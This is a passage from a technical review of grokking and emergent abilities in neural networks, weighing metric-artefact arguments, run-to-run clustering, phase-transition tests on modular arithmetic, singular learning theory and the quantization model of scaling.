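Restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before test loss does, but this does not support the view that the jump is an artefact of the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about different ways of scoring the same outputs, whereas restricted loss scores altered outputs, because it ignores everything outside the key frequencies. Although part of the network was improving at that stage, the unaltered network still failed on unseen pairs, and its overall performance was not improving.

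The sum of squared weights and the critical dimension from *Two Speeds of Learning* also change early, and researchers can calculate both without knowing how the network adds. However, weight decay tends to lower the sum of squared weights whether or not a generalising solution is forming. Researchers therefore needed to know the mechanism to show that the early change was progress on addition.

Grokking thus passes the standard test for ruling out a metric artefact. It also shows that passing this test doesn't prove a capability appeared all at once, because a smooth change can be measurable in a network's parts without showing up in any score of its answers.

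### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Some jumps in language models also remain when the score is continuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same time in training. A change that appears in several continuous measures at once is unlikely to come from a pass mark in any one of them.

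The most extensive evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pre-training loss, the average loss on the text a model learns from, instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

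Models with the same pre-training loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these were MMLU and C-Eval, sets of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese. The other two were GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and its Chinese translation.

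Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability of the right option also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement doesn't show any ability to answer the questions. Suppose the right answer is equally often A, B, C or D. A model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and scores fell below that level only after the loss reached the threshold.

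Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then reflect less confidence in wrong answers. Du and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work that tracked only the probability of the right options, since wrong options can become more probable at the same time. A continuous score is therefore a fair test only if it measures the ability in question.

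This is a strong reply for those multiple-choice tasks, but it doesn't show a discontinuity. Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually beyond the threshold, so the curve bends but doesn't jump. They did not apply continuous scores to the two sets of word problems, which require a whole chain of correct reasoning, so the effect of long answers could still contribute to the apparent jump there. Their smaller models, which were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed near chance on all four sets and so add little evidence about what happens beyond the threshold. The value of 2.2 also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

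It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. To do well on MMLU, a model must know the answers and how to respond to multiple-choice questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends removing worked examples from the prompt and varying its wording, because an apparent new ability may partly be an ability to infer the task from examples. Du and colleagues did not test for a link with grokking, but they suggest one, since a model may already have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while still underfitting its training text as a whole.

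### Two clusters of training runs

Most studies of model size train one model at each size, so a jump between two sizes could also be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of chance by training small transformers from 200 random starts at each network size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

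At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that added the longer numbers well and one that failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. The same series of sizes could produce a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the random start.

Suppose a successful network scores 95% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three sizes. The average scores are 23%, 50% and 77%, which looks like steady improvement, although no network scores near 50%. Someone who trains one network at each size will probably see a jump, but its position is partly random. Averaging hides that each network either has the ability or lacks it, and training one network per size makes a gradual change in probability look like a fixed threshold.

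In a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among successful networks, the average rose throughout. The dip came from a lower chance of success, so even a decline in the average need not mean that larger networks are worse at a task once they have learned it.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters by using a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the answers. The clusters remained. This score still emphasises the worst token, as exact match does, and an average over all tokens might show less separation. But a continuous score has no pass mark that could split one group of similar networks into two.

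They also tested an existing language model, Qwen2.5, in a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random starts for each mixture:

| Share of MMLU in the training text | Accuracy on MMLU |
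|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| above 20% | around 25% or more in all runs |

With the 10% mixture, the distribution of loss on the right answers across runs also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). With the 5% mixture, models with similar accuracy formed separate clusters when compared by loss. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached at least about 25% accuracy in every run with the 10% mixture, so a larger model acquired the ability more reliably.

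Guessing on four-option questions gives an accuracy of 25%. The main division was therefore between models that produced valid answers and models that did not, and it had little to do with knowledge of the subjects. Partly resetting a trained model also differs from training a new one, so the experiment doesn't show how often full-sized models would split this way. It does show that differences between runs can be real even under a continuous score, which the artefact argument does not account for.

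Zhao and colleagues found another case in grammar. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler wrong one. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. If seven in ten networks learned the right rule and three learned the wrong one, the average would also be 70%, even though each network would score either 100% or 0%.

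The same caution applies to grokking. When delays vary as much as they did in Manir and Rupa's runs, an average curve describes any single network poorly. But each run's curve follows one network throughout training, while a comparison of model sizes uses a different network for each size, so the jump within a run can't come from chance differences between networks.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

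Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. Their critics often reply that the underlying change is a real break. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one can leave the others open:

- *The curve is steep.* This depends on the score, the axis and how closely the measurements are spaced. In Nanda and colleagues' run, test loss is steep as well as accuracy, so the claim holds for grokking under both scores.
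- *The underlying change is discontinuous.* This would require a quantity that jumps however finely one measures it.
- *The change was unpredictable.* This depends on what the forecaster knew beforehand and which method she used.

A steep rise in a score is poor evidence of a discontinuity. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* proves that a score can rise in arbitrarily small steps and still produce a jump once someone applies a pass mark. During training, the optimiser changes each weight only slightly at every step, and the loss is a continuous function of the weights. With small enough steps, the loss curve can therefore be very steep but can't have a literal break. Finite-size tests can check whether the rise approaches a break as the task or the network grows.

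Model size poses a different problem because it may increase only in discrete steps. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well before the depth at which most runs succeeded. This was an abrupt change in what training could produce, but there is no depth between two and three layers, so it makes little sense to ask whether the change was continuous.

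Whether a jump can be predicted is a separate question from how steep it is. The delay law of Truong and colleagues predicted fairly accurately when networks would grok, although the rise was steep. Restricted loss changes smoothly but doesn't show when the jump will come. The definition of emergence used by Wei and colleagues rules out only prediction by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. An ability that meets this definition can still be predictable from something else, such as the error rate per token.

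The GPT-3 results suggest that such a forecast might work for arithmetic, but Schaeffer and colleagues analysed existing models and did not predict the score of a new one. A forecaster would also have to know how q will change with size. For ten-token answers, predicting q = 0.9 when it is actually 0.99 would give an exact-match score of 35% instead of 90%. If a task is useless unless every step is right, this difference matters in practice, even if a smoother score replaces exact match.

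Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects to defining emergence by any of these outward signs. If researchers built only models large enough to have every ability easily, he argues, they would never see an ability appear with size, but it would still have causes inside the network. He therefore wants to define emergence by how a system's parts jointly produce an ability, whether or not it appears suddenly. On that view, the circle algorithm could count as emergent even in networks that learn it without delay, and a jump in test accuracy would be neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. This definition avoids the dispute about metrics, but it doesn't address how much warning a developer would have, which is the question that made the jumps important.

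## Whether grokking is a phase transition in the physical sense

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, and some mean only that test accuracy rises steeply. Physicists use the term more strictly, for changes such as boiling, in which a property of a substance changes abruptly at a definite temperature. If grokking is a phase transition in this stricter sense, the change should vary predictably with the size of the system, which experiments on modular addition can test.

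### What physicists require

When water boils at normal pressure, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity being varied. Density can serve as the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes liquid from steam. At 100 °C the density drops by a factor of about 1,600. Boiling is a first-order transition, meaning that two distinct states are equally stable at the transition and can coexist, like droplets in steam.

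Iron, by contrast, loses its magnetism in a continuous transition. As it heats up, its magnetisation falls more and more steeply, but without a jump, until it reaches zero at about 770 °C. Near the transition, many quantities follow power laws, and physicists call the powers critical exponents.

In a finite system, the probability of each state changes smoothly with temperature, so there is no true jump or infinitely steep slope. These appear only in the limit of infinite size. A glass of water has so many molecules that its difference from an infinite system doesn't matter, but a modular arithmetic table with p = 113 is small. The rival hypothesis is that grokking is a smooth crossover, a change that looks steep in a finite system but stays rounded however large the system becomes. Experimenters can't distinguish the two from one steep curve, so they have to compare several sizes and check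 whether the change keeps getting sharper.

Applying the physical definition to a neural network requires choosing a control parameter, an order parameter and a measure of size. Liu and colleagues' phase diagram doesn't settle whether grokking is a phase transition in this sense, because its borders are based on fixed accuracy thresholds. The choice of control parameter matters most, because a transition in the fraction of data used for training is found by comparing separate networks, while grokking happens within a single network as it trains.

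### A first-order transition in theory

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a phase transition for the two-layer network from *Grokking modular arithmetic*, whose hidden units square their input. In this theory, the network trains by gradient descent with weight decay and a small amount of random noise at every step, until its starting weights no longer matter. It is then in what physicists call equilibrium, where the weights keep moving but the probability of each arrangement of weights stays fixed.

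In a very wide network, each hidden unit then behaves independently, given the error that the network as a whole still makes. A Fourier transform also separates the frequencies. Let Φ be the squared strength of the wave at one frequency in a unit's input weights, assuming equal strength for a and b. The probability of Φ is proportional to e^(−pS), where

S = Φ − AΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³

A = 2σ_a²p²ε²/(Nσ⁴).

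Here N is the number of hidden units, σ² is the noise strength, σ_a² is a constant that sets the size of the output weights, and ε is the share of the target the network has not yet learned.

The first term of S is the penalty that ordinary weight decay puts on the wave. The second is the wave's benefit, since a wave helps reduce the error. This benefit requires waves in both a and b, so it grows with the square of Φ, and for a weak wave it is smaller than the penalty. The third term is an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues add to keep the wave from growing without limit.

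Taking γ = 3 makes the result easy to see. At A = 2, the formula becomes Φ(1 − Φ)², which is zero at both Φ = 0 and Φ = 1 and positive between them. A unit with no wave and a unit with a strong wave are then equally probable. The table shows how many times as probable the strong wave is as no wave, if one ignores the widths of the two minima:

| | A = 1.9 | A = 2 | A = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 11 | 0.37 | 1 | 3.4 |
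| p = 113 | 0.00004 | 1 | 250,000 |

The preference shifts gradually at p = 11, but at p = 113 it reverses almost completely over the same range of A. In the limit of infinite p, it reverses at a single point. A smooth formula can therefore produce a sharp transition in a large system.

However, reducing the noise a little gives waves to only some of the units. As these units acquire waves, the network's error falls, A falls with it, and further waves lose their advantage. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing a vapour, where each droplet that forms relieves the pressure that would have produced more droplets. They call the result a mixed phase. For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, it begins when σ² has fallen to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, where the error is about 70% of its original size. With still less noise, units without waves become very improbable.

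The theory accounts for two experimental findings. The strong waves match the cosines in the weights of trained networks. Before the transition, the network behaves like a model with fixed features and needs a number of examples proportional to p², consistent with the limit that Mohamadi and colleagues proved.

But Rubin and colleagues' theory doesn't explain delayed generalisation. They vary noise, width and sample size rather than training time, and an equilibrium has no memorisation phase before generalisation. Their calculation for modular addition uses the complete table, so there are no unseen pairs. They acknowledge that their approximation, which replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, removes the generalisation gap.

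The results for modular addition also come from solving the equations numerically, and were not compared with trained networks. Rubin and colleagues did train networks on a different task, whose target combines a linear and a cubic function of one hidden direction in the input. They trained 200 networks at each scale. As they enlarged the network, the input and the dataset together, the onset of cubic learning became sharper and the weights matched the predicted distribution more closely.

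In another experiment on the cubic task, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths on 600 examples for seven million epochs. When they reduced the width from 2,800 to 700 units, the new minima appeared in the distribution of weights, and at 700 units the test loss dropped sharply after a long delay. The transition and the delay can therefore occur in the same networks, but this doesn't show that the drop in test loss during training is itself a first-order transition.

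### A test across sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, test for a transition in trained transformers. They treat the modulus p as the size and the training fraction as the control parameter. Every network has two layers and a width of 128. They train on addition for 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.8, with 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 runs in all.

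Their order parameter comes from the network's representations of held-out pairs just before the output layer. They find the independent directions in which these representations vary and compare the five strongest with the rest:

m = ln(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all others).

m is 0 if the five directions contain half the variance and about 4.6 if they contain 99%. A network whose representations are organised along a few waves should have a high m. Bi and colleagues average m over the last 40 checkpoints of each run.

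The measure can be computed without knowing the key frequencies, but it matches the circle algorithm only roughly. Each circle takes up two directions, so a network with five key frequencies would need ten directions. Using three directions instead of five led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened the contrast.

As p increased, the rise in m with training fraction became steeper and occurred over a narrower range. To check whether the curves share a boundary, Bi and colleagues adapted a ratio that physicists use for magnets, the Binder cumulant:

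U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average, in this case over the 50 runs.

In a hot magnet, the magnetisation m scatters around zero in a bell curve, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ is 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. In a cold magnet, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ is about ⟨m²⟩² and U is about 2/3. A larger magnet comes closer to these limits than a smaller one, so its curve of U against temperature is lower on the hot side and higher on the cold side, and the two curves must cross.

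At a continuous transition, the curves for all large sizes cross at the same point. The standard scaling formula for a system of size p is

m = p^(−β/ν) F((f − f_c) p^(1/ν)),

where f is the control parameter, f_c its critical value, F a function common to all sizes, and β and ν critical exponents. At f = f_c, changing the size multiplies m by a factor but leaves the shape of its distribution the same. The factor cancels in U, because its fourth power appears above and below the line.

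The curves for addition crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, with no significant drift as p increased. Bi and colleagues then ran a finer test with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. The crossings moved to about 0.418, and their spread shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

These crossings are less reliable than they would be for a magnet. The values of m are positive rather than symmetric around zero, so U approaches 2/3 whenever all runs agree, whether or not they have generalised. Bi and colleagues therefore rely only on the crossings. But adding a constant to m also changes U, and the zero point of m depends on how many directions go into the top group, rather than on symmetry as it does for a magnet. Bi and colleagues also average only the main group of crossings, leaving out any elsewhere.

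### Testing for a smooth crossover

The case against a smooth crossover depends on how much m varies between runs. At each p, Bi and colleagues found the largest variance across training fractions, then tested how it grows with p. They compared a power law, which grows without limit, with the curve 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. Each had two free parameters. The power law did better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Its advantage was 11.4 points on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the fine one.

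When two fits have the same number of parameters, the difference in their AIC depends only on their squared errors. If each prime contributes one peak, the levelling curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law on the coarse grid and about 16 times on the fine one. This is clear evidence against that curve, but the fine-grid comparison uses six points. The curve would also fit badly if the peak rose slowly, then fast, and levelled off only beyond p = 397, which would still be a crossover. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple alternative.

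The measure also differs from the one in physics. For a magnet, physicists multiply the variance of m by the size of the system, and near a transition the product grows without limit. The variance alone shrinks with size at a continuous transition and stays level at a first-order one. Bi and colleagues multiply it by 50, the number of runs, at every p, so the growth they saw is in the variance between runs itself, possibly because m is a logarithm with no upper limit. The standard theory doesn't predict such growth for either kind of transition.

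### First-order or continuous?

Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition they found is continuous or first-order. On the coarse grid, the minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p, was 0.001 ± 0.157, which leans towards a continuous transition. On the fine grid, the minimum was negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order transition.

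A negative U means that a minority of runs have much higher values of m than the rest. For example, U would be −0.67 if a fifth of the runs ended at the same high value and the others at zero. The runs would then form two clusters, as Zhao and colleagues found on other tasks. But the distributions of m had a single peak in every condition near the boundary, and a single peak with a long tail can also make U negative.

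In Rubin and colleagues' theory of the mixed phase, the two states coexist among the units of one network. With many units, every run would end up with a similar share of units that carry waves, so the runs would form one cluster. The absence of two clusters therefore doesn't count against the mixed phase. A more direct test would be to check for two groups of units within each network. Doshi and colleagues found such groups when they trained networks on data with some false answers, though they were not testing for a phase transition.

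Attempts to measure the critical exponents also failed. Estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3 depending on which primes Bi and colleagues compared. The largest prime is less than eight times the smallest, and physicists usually need a wider range of sizes to determine exponents.

Subtraction and multiplication gave similar evidence of a boundary. In the original coarse sweeps, the boundary was at about 0.41 for addition, 0.43 for multiplication and 0.47 for subtraction. Multiplication of nonzero numbers has the same structure as addition, so the 0.02 difference between them gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The higher value for subtraction is plausible, since swapping the two numbers changes the answer and a training pair therefore gives less information about the reversed pair.

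### Training time and the boundary

Bi and colleagues tested which training fractions lead to organised representations by the end of training, not how suddenly those representations arise. A network that generalises at once can end with the same m as one that generalises after 30,000 steps. The boundary could therefore be a true phase transition even if every network above it improved gradually, and a network could grok abruptly even if the boundary were a crossover.

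The step limit also ends training at different stages for different primes. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 pairs each. At a training fraction of 0.4, that allows about 18,000 passes through the training data for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397. Each pass through a larger table contains more information, and weight decay acts per step, so it isn't obvious which sizes are at a disadvantage. But the step limit may cause some of the sharpening with p.

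Mohamadi and colleagues' result for networks that learn features gives another reason to doubt that the boundary would stay near 0.4 in very large tables. If the result holds beyond their set-up, the smallest sufficient fraction should fall towards zero as p grows, unless another factor, such as the step limit or the fixed width, keeps it higher.

### Slow relaxation instead of a transition

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues cited by Bi and colleagues, argues that grokking is a slow relaxation like that of glass, not a phase transition. When a liquid cools too fast to crystallise, it becomes a glass, whose molecules keep rearranging towards more stable states, but so slowly that the material seems solid. On this view, memorisation corresponds to the rapidly cooled state, and the network generalises late because it takes a long time to leave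 that state.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) gives a related account for arithmetic modulo 97. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. These settings form narrow ravines and wide valleys, and random movement during training is more likely to end in a wide valley because it has more room. If the generalising solution lies in such a valley, the network will eventually drift there.

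Random drift can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues used the full training set for every step, which removes the randomness of small batches, and their networks still grokked. Weight decay moves such a network in a steady direction. Random drift may better explain grokking in runs with small batches and no weight decay, such as Power and colleagues' division run.

Bi and colleagues argue that slow relaxation alone would not naturally produce common crossings and growing differences between runs. Their argument is weakened because a fixed limit on training steps can create a boundary by itself when having less data delays grokking. Longer training would help separate the explanations, since a boundary between equilibrium states should stay fixed, while one caused by slow relaxation should move to smaller training fractions.

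Varma and colleagues' results suggest that at least part of the boundary near 0.4 would move. One of their networks at p = 113 eventually generalised from 12% of the table, and their critical dataset size is also far below 40%. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but this boundary is unlikely to be the final limit on generalisation for this task.

### Training time as temperature

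Some models of grokking have a continuous transition with critical exponents that can be calculated exactly. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solve two such models in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, and also calculate the probability of grokking and the distribution of waiting times. They attribute grokking in these models to the locality of the rule, and test their predictions on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Modular addition has no neighbouring inputs, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

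Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, look for a continuous transition in modular addition itself. They trained 30 two-layer networks, each with 500 squaring units, on half of the addition table for p = 97, using strong weight decay. All the networks reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. They treat the training epoch as the control parameter, analogous to temperature, and weight decay as analogous to an external magnetic field. Their order parameter is the sum of squared weights.

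They then apply renormalisation, which physicists use to calculate critical exponents. This involves merging neighbouring parts of a system into blocks and calculating how strongly the blocks affect one another. Near a continuous transition, a small departure from the critical point grows by a constant factor with each round of merging, and the exponents can be calculated from such factors.

Hidden units have no natural neighbours, so Chen and colleagues construct them as follows:

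1. They measure the coupling between every two units by how much changing the size of one unit's weights alters the effect on the loss of changing the other's.
2. They arrange the units along a line so that strongly coupled ones tend to be close together.
3. They merge adjacent units in pairs and record the average coupling between first and second neighbours before and after.
4. They repeat this at 13 epochs and five strengths of weight decay, and fit a linear rule to the 65 results.

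The rule has two growth factors, 1.571 and 1.616 (leaving out a minus sign on the second). Their base-2 logarithms are 0.652 and 0.692, and standard formulas turn these two numbers into five exponents. The correlation exponent ν, for example, is 1/0.692, or 1.44. Chen and colleagues also estimated each exponent directly from the training runs:

| Exponent | What it describes | Direct estimate | From merging |
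|---|---|---|---|
| α | differences in training loss between runs | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| β | change in the sum of squared weights | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| γ | differences in that sum between runs | 0.480 | 0.438 |
| ν | narrowing of the transition as p grows | 1.400 | 1.444 |
| δ | response to a change in weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 |

The five predictions match the direct estimates to within 10%, but these matches are not independent of one another. The two growth factors are so similar that using their geometric mean, 1.593, in place of both still gives predictions within 11% of every direct estimate. The direct estimates of α, β and γ also come from different stretches of training, and in each stretch the distance from the critical epoch varies by a factor of only about three. Many curves look like power laws over such a short range, and the fitted power can depend strongly on where the range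 begins.

The constructed line is only weakly local. The closest 2.5% of pairs have on average about twice the coupling of the most distant 2.5%, yet the rule keeps only the couplings between first and second neighbours. The critical epoch is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues chose epoch 145, when test accuracy rose fastest, but differences in the sum of squared weights peaked at epoch 118. They call the scheme an effective description because separate training runs are not the equilibrium states that the physical formulas assume.

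Chen and colleagues' most direct evidence on sudden generalisation comes from comparing seven values of the modulus p. In 350 runs, they recorded the epoch at which each network reached 50% test accuracy. The spread of these epochs, relative to their average, fell roughly as p^(−0.71), so quadrupling p would make it about 2.7 times smaller. The average accuracy curves also became steeper as p increased, and they nearly coincided when the researchers stretched the time axis by p^(1/1.444). Averaging can only make a rise look more gradual, so the rise in individual runs must also have become shorter relative to the time before it occurred.

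This is some of the best evidence that the jump in time sharpens as the task grows, but it doesn't require a critical point, because a larger table also averages out more of the chance differences between runs. If the timing depended on about p independent random contributions, the relative spread would fall as p^(−0.5), and with p² contributions it would fall as 1/p. The measured exponent lies between these two.

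### Avalanches in the gradients

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, borrows from a model of earthquakes in which a stressed point passes some of its load to its neighbours and may push them over their limits. Wang assigns each weight's gradient to a point in a random graph and sets a threshold so that a tenth of the points start above it. Every point above the threshold passes 30% of its value to its neighbours. This repeats until no point exceeds the threshold or a maximum number of rounds is reached. The size of the resulting avalanche is the total number of times points passed on part of their value.

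Wang then compares networks of different sizes. If the size of the largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights, then D is the effective dimension. Independent random gradients give D = 1, so a network with ten times as many weights has a largest avalanche ten times as large. With D = 1.2, the largest avalanche would be about 16 times as large.

The paper reports that D rose from 0.90 before the jump to 1.20 after it. These numbers are for XOR (deciding whether two bits differ), not modular addition. XOR has only four possible inputs, and Wang trained and tested on the same four, so the networks could not memorise first and generalise later.

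In a companion paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), Wang applied the method to transformers trained on 80% of the table for p = 59. D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after. The XOR paper describes this result as identical to its own, but D had risen on XOR. The companion paper interprets the opposite directions as a sign that D = 1 is a critical value that D moves towards in both tasks.

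That interpretation is weak. D does not settle at 1 in either task, and any quantity that is above 1 before an event and below 1 afterwards has to pass through 1. The crossing also came before grokking, defined here as test accuracy reaching 99%. By then, D was already 0.89 for p = 59 and 0.91 for p = 47.

D stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked, and its values in those runs separated from those in successful runs 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy jumped. Wang therefore proposes D as an early warning. But the failed runs came from a wider range of network sizes than the successful ones, and D is itself a comparison across sizes. The crossing is also visible only after one lines up the runs by the time at which they grokked, so someone watching the runs could not have used it to predict grokking.

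### The volume of good solutions

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant weights, describes a solution by the volume of the region of weight settings around it whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the region extends √ε to either side of zero, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. A smaller λ means that more weight settings near the solution do almost as well.

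The coefficient matters for a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each setting of the weights given n training examples. The probability of the region around a solution is about e^(−F), with

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss of the solution. The first term measures fit and the second complexity. With 4,000 examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 10 gains about 83 in the second term. It is then as probable as a competitor even if its loss is 0.02 higher on each example. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ must win once n is large enough. The most probable solution can switch suddenly at a critical n, and in a large system this would be a first-order transition.

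Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive the coefficient for two-layer networks with squaring units. Each of K units has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying its input weights by 2 and dividing its output weights by 4 changes nothing, which removes one degree of freedom. For a typical solution, as long as the units are not too many, this gives

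λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 97 and 500 units, λ is 72,500, barely below half the number of weights, the value for a model with no redundancy. The formula is more informative when a solution effectively uses fewer distinct units, because under further conditions K is then that smaller number of units and λ drops in proportion. A generalising solution with less effective complexity than a memorising one would therefore be more probable. Varma and colleagues give a similar explanation, attributing the generalising solution's advantage to its smaller weights.

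Cullen and colleagues estimated λ from the training data and found that it tracked the start of generalisation. λ also varied with the severity of grokking under different training settings. They don't claim that λ explains the delay. The theory concerns what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking happens with a fixed training set. The theory can be used to identify which solution is preferred, but the optimiser determines when the network reaches it.

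*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) applies the same theory to small networks that grok, and notes that the coefficient is very hard to measure. Researchers estimate it from noisy steps around the trained weights, which requires careful tuning. Even when the estimate falls as test accuracy rises, this is only a correlation, and weight norms also fall as accuracy rises.

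### Conflicts and replication

The accounts differ most clearly on the kind of transition. Rubin and colleagues derive a first-order one, while Chen and colleagues fit the exponents of a continuous one to almost the same network. Both could be right, because noise at equilibrium and time during training are different control parameters, but they can't both describe the jump in a training run. Chen and colleagues measured that jump on modular addition, whereas Rubin and colleagues trained networks only on the cubic task. According to the glass account, there is no phase transition at all, and Bi and colleagues' data don't rule out either kind.

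Singular learning theory conflicts less with the other accounts, since a preference for one solution is compatible with reaching it quickly or slowly. Wang's two papers are harder to reconcile with each other than with other researchers' work.

These results have had little replication. Bi and colleagues repeated their own test on a finer grid and on two more operations, which supports a boundary in the training fraction for that transformer and training limit. Wang found the same fall in D with a second modulus, but D changed in the opposite direction on a second task. Chen and colleagues cite both groups but use a different network, order parameter and control parameter, so their results replicate neither. Two separate papers have applied the local learning coefficient to grokking, but using the same method does not in itself replicate a result. A useful next experiment would run Bi and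 colleagues' grid for ten or a hundred times as many steps and record whether and when each network generalises.

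## What carries over to language models

Developers train language models very differently from the networks that learn modular addition, and these differences affect whether grokking can happen and what it would look like.

| | Modular addition, p = 113 | Pre-training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 3,830 pairs | often hundreds of billions of tokens or more |
| Passes through the data | about 10,000 before test accuracy nears 100% | usually about one |
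| Skills to learn | one | a great many at once |
| Right answers | exactly one per input | often several reasonable continuations |
| Test | unseen pairs from the same table | different tasks, such as exam questions |

The number of passes over the training data matters most. If a model reads each text only once, its loss on every new batch measures performance on unseen text, so the average training loss can't fall far below the test loss. Recurring facts and passages are an exception, since a model could memorise these first and learn a general rule later.

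The number of skills matters too, because a sudden gain in one skill may hardly change the average loss.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly with size, roughly as a power law, even when particular abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is a sum of many small jumps. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most often needed quanta first, and the share of examples that need the k-th quantum is

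p_k ∝ k^(−(α + 1)),

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose learning a quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. Once a model has learned n quanta, its avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over the quanta it has not learned, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α).

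Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure from 500 versions of sparse parity, each with its own 3 hidden bits out of 100. Extra input bits indicate which version to solve. They set α to 0.4, so the most common version makes up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. Going from guessing to perfect answers on the hundredth version therefore lowers a network's average loss by only about 0.05% of its starting value. During training, the loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

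A smooth curve can therefore contain jumps, but it is less clear that this happens in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they explain by assuming that those predictions need several quanta. That assumption makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to almost any smooth curve. They also acknowledge that the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

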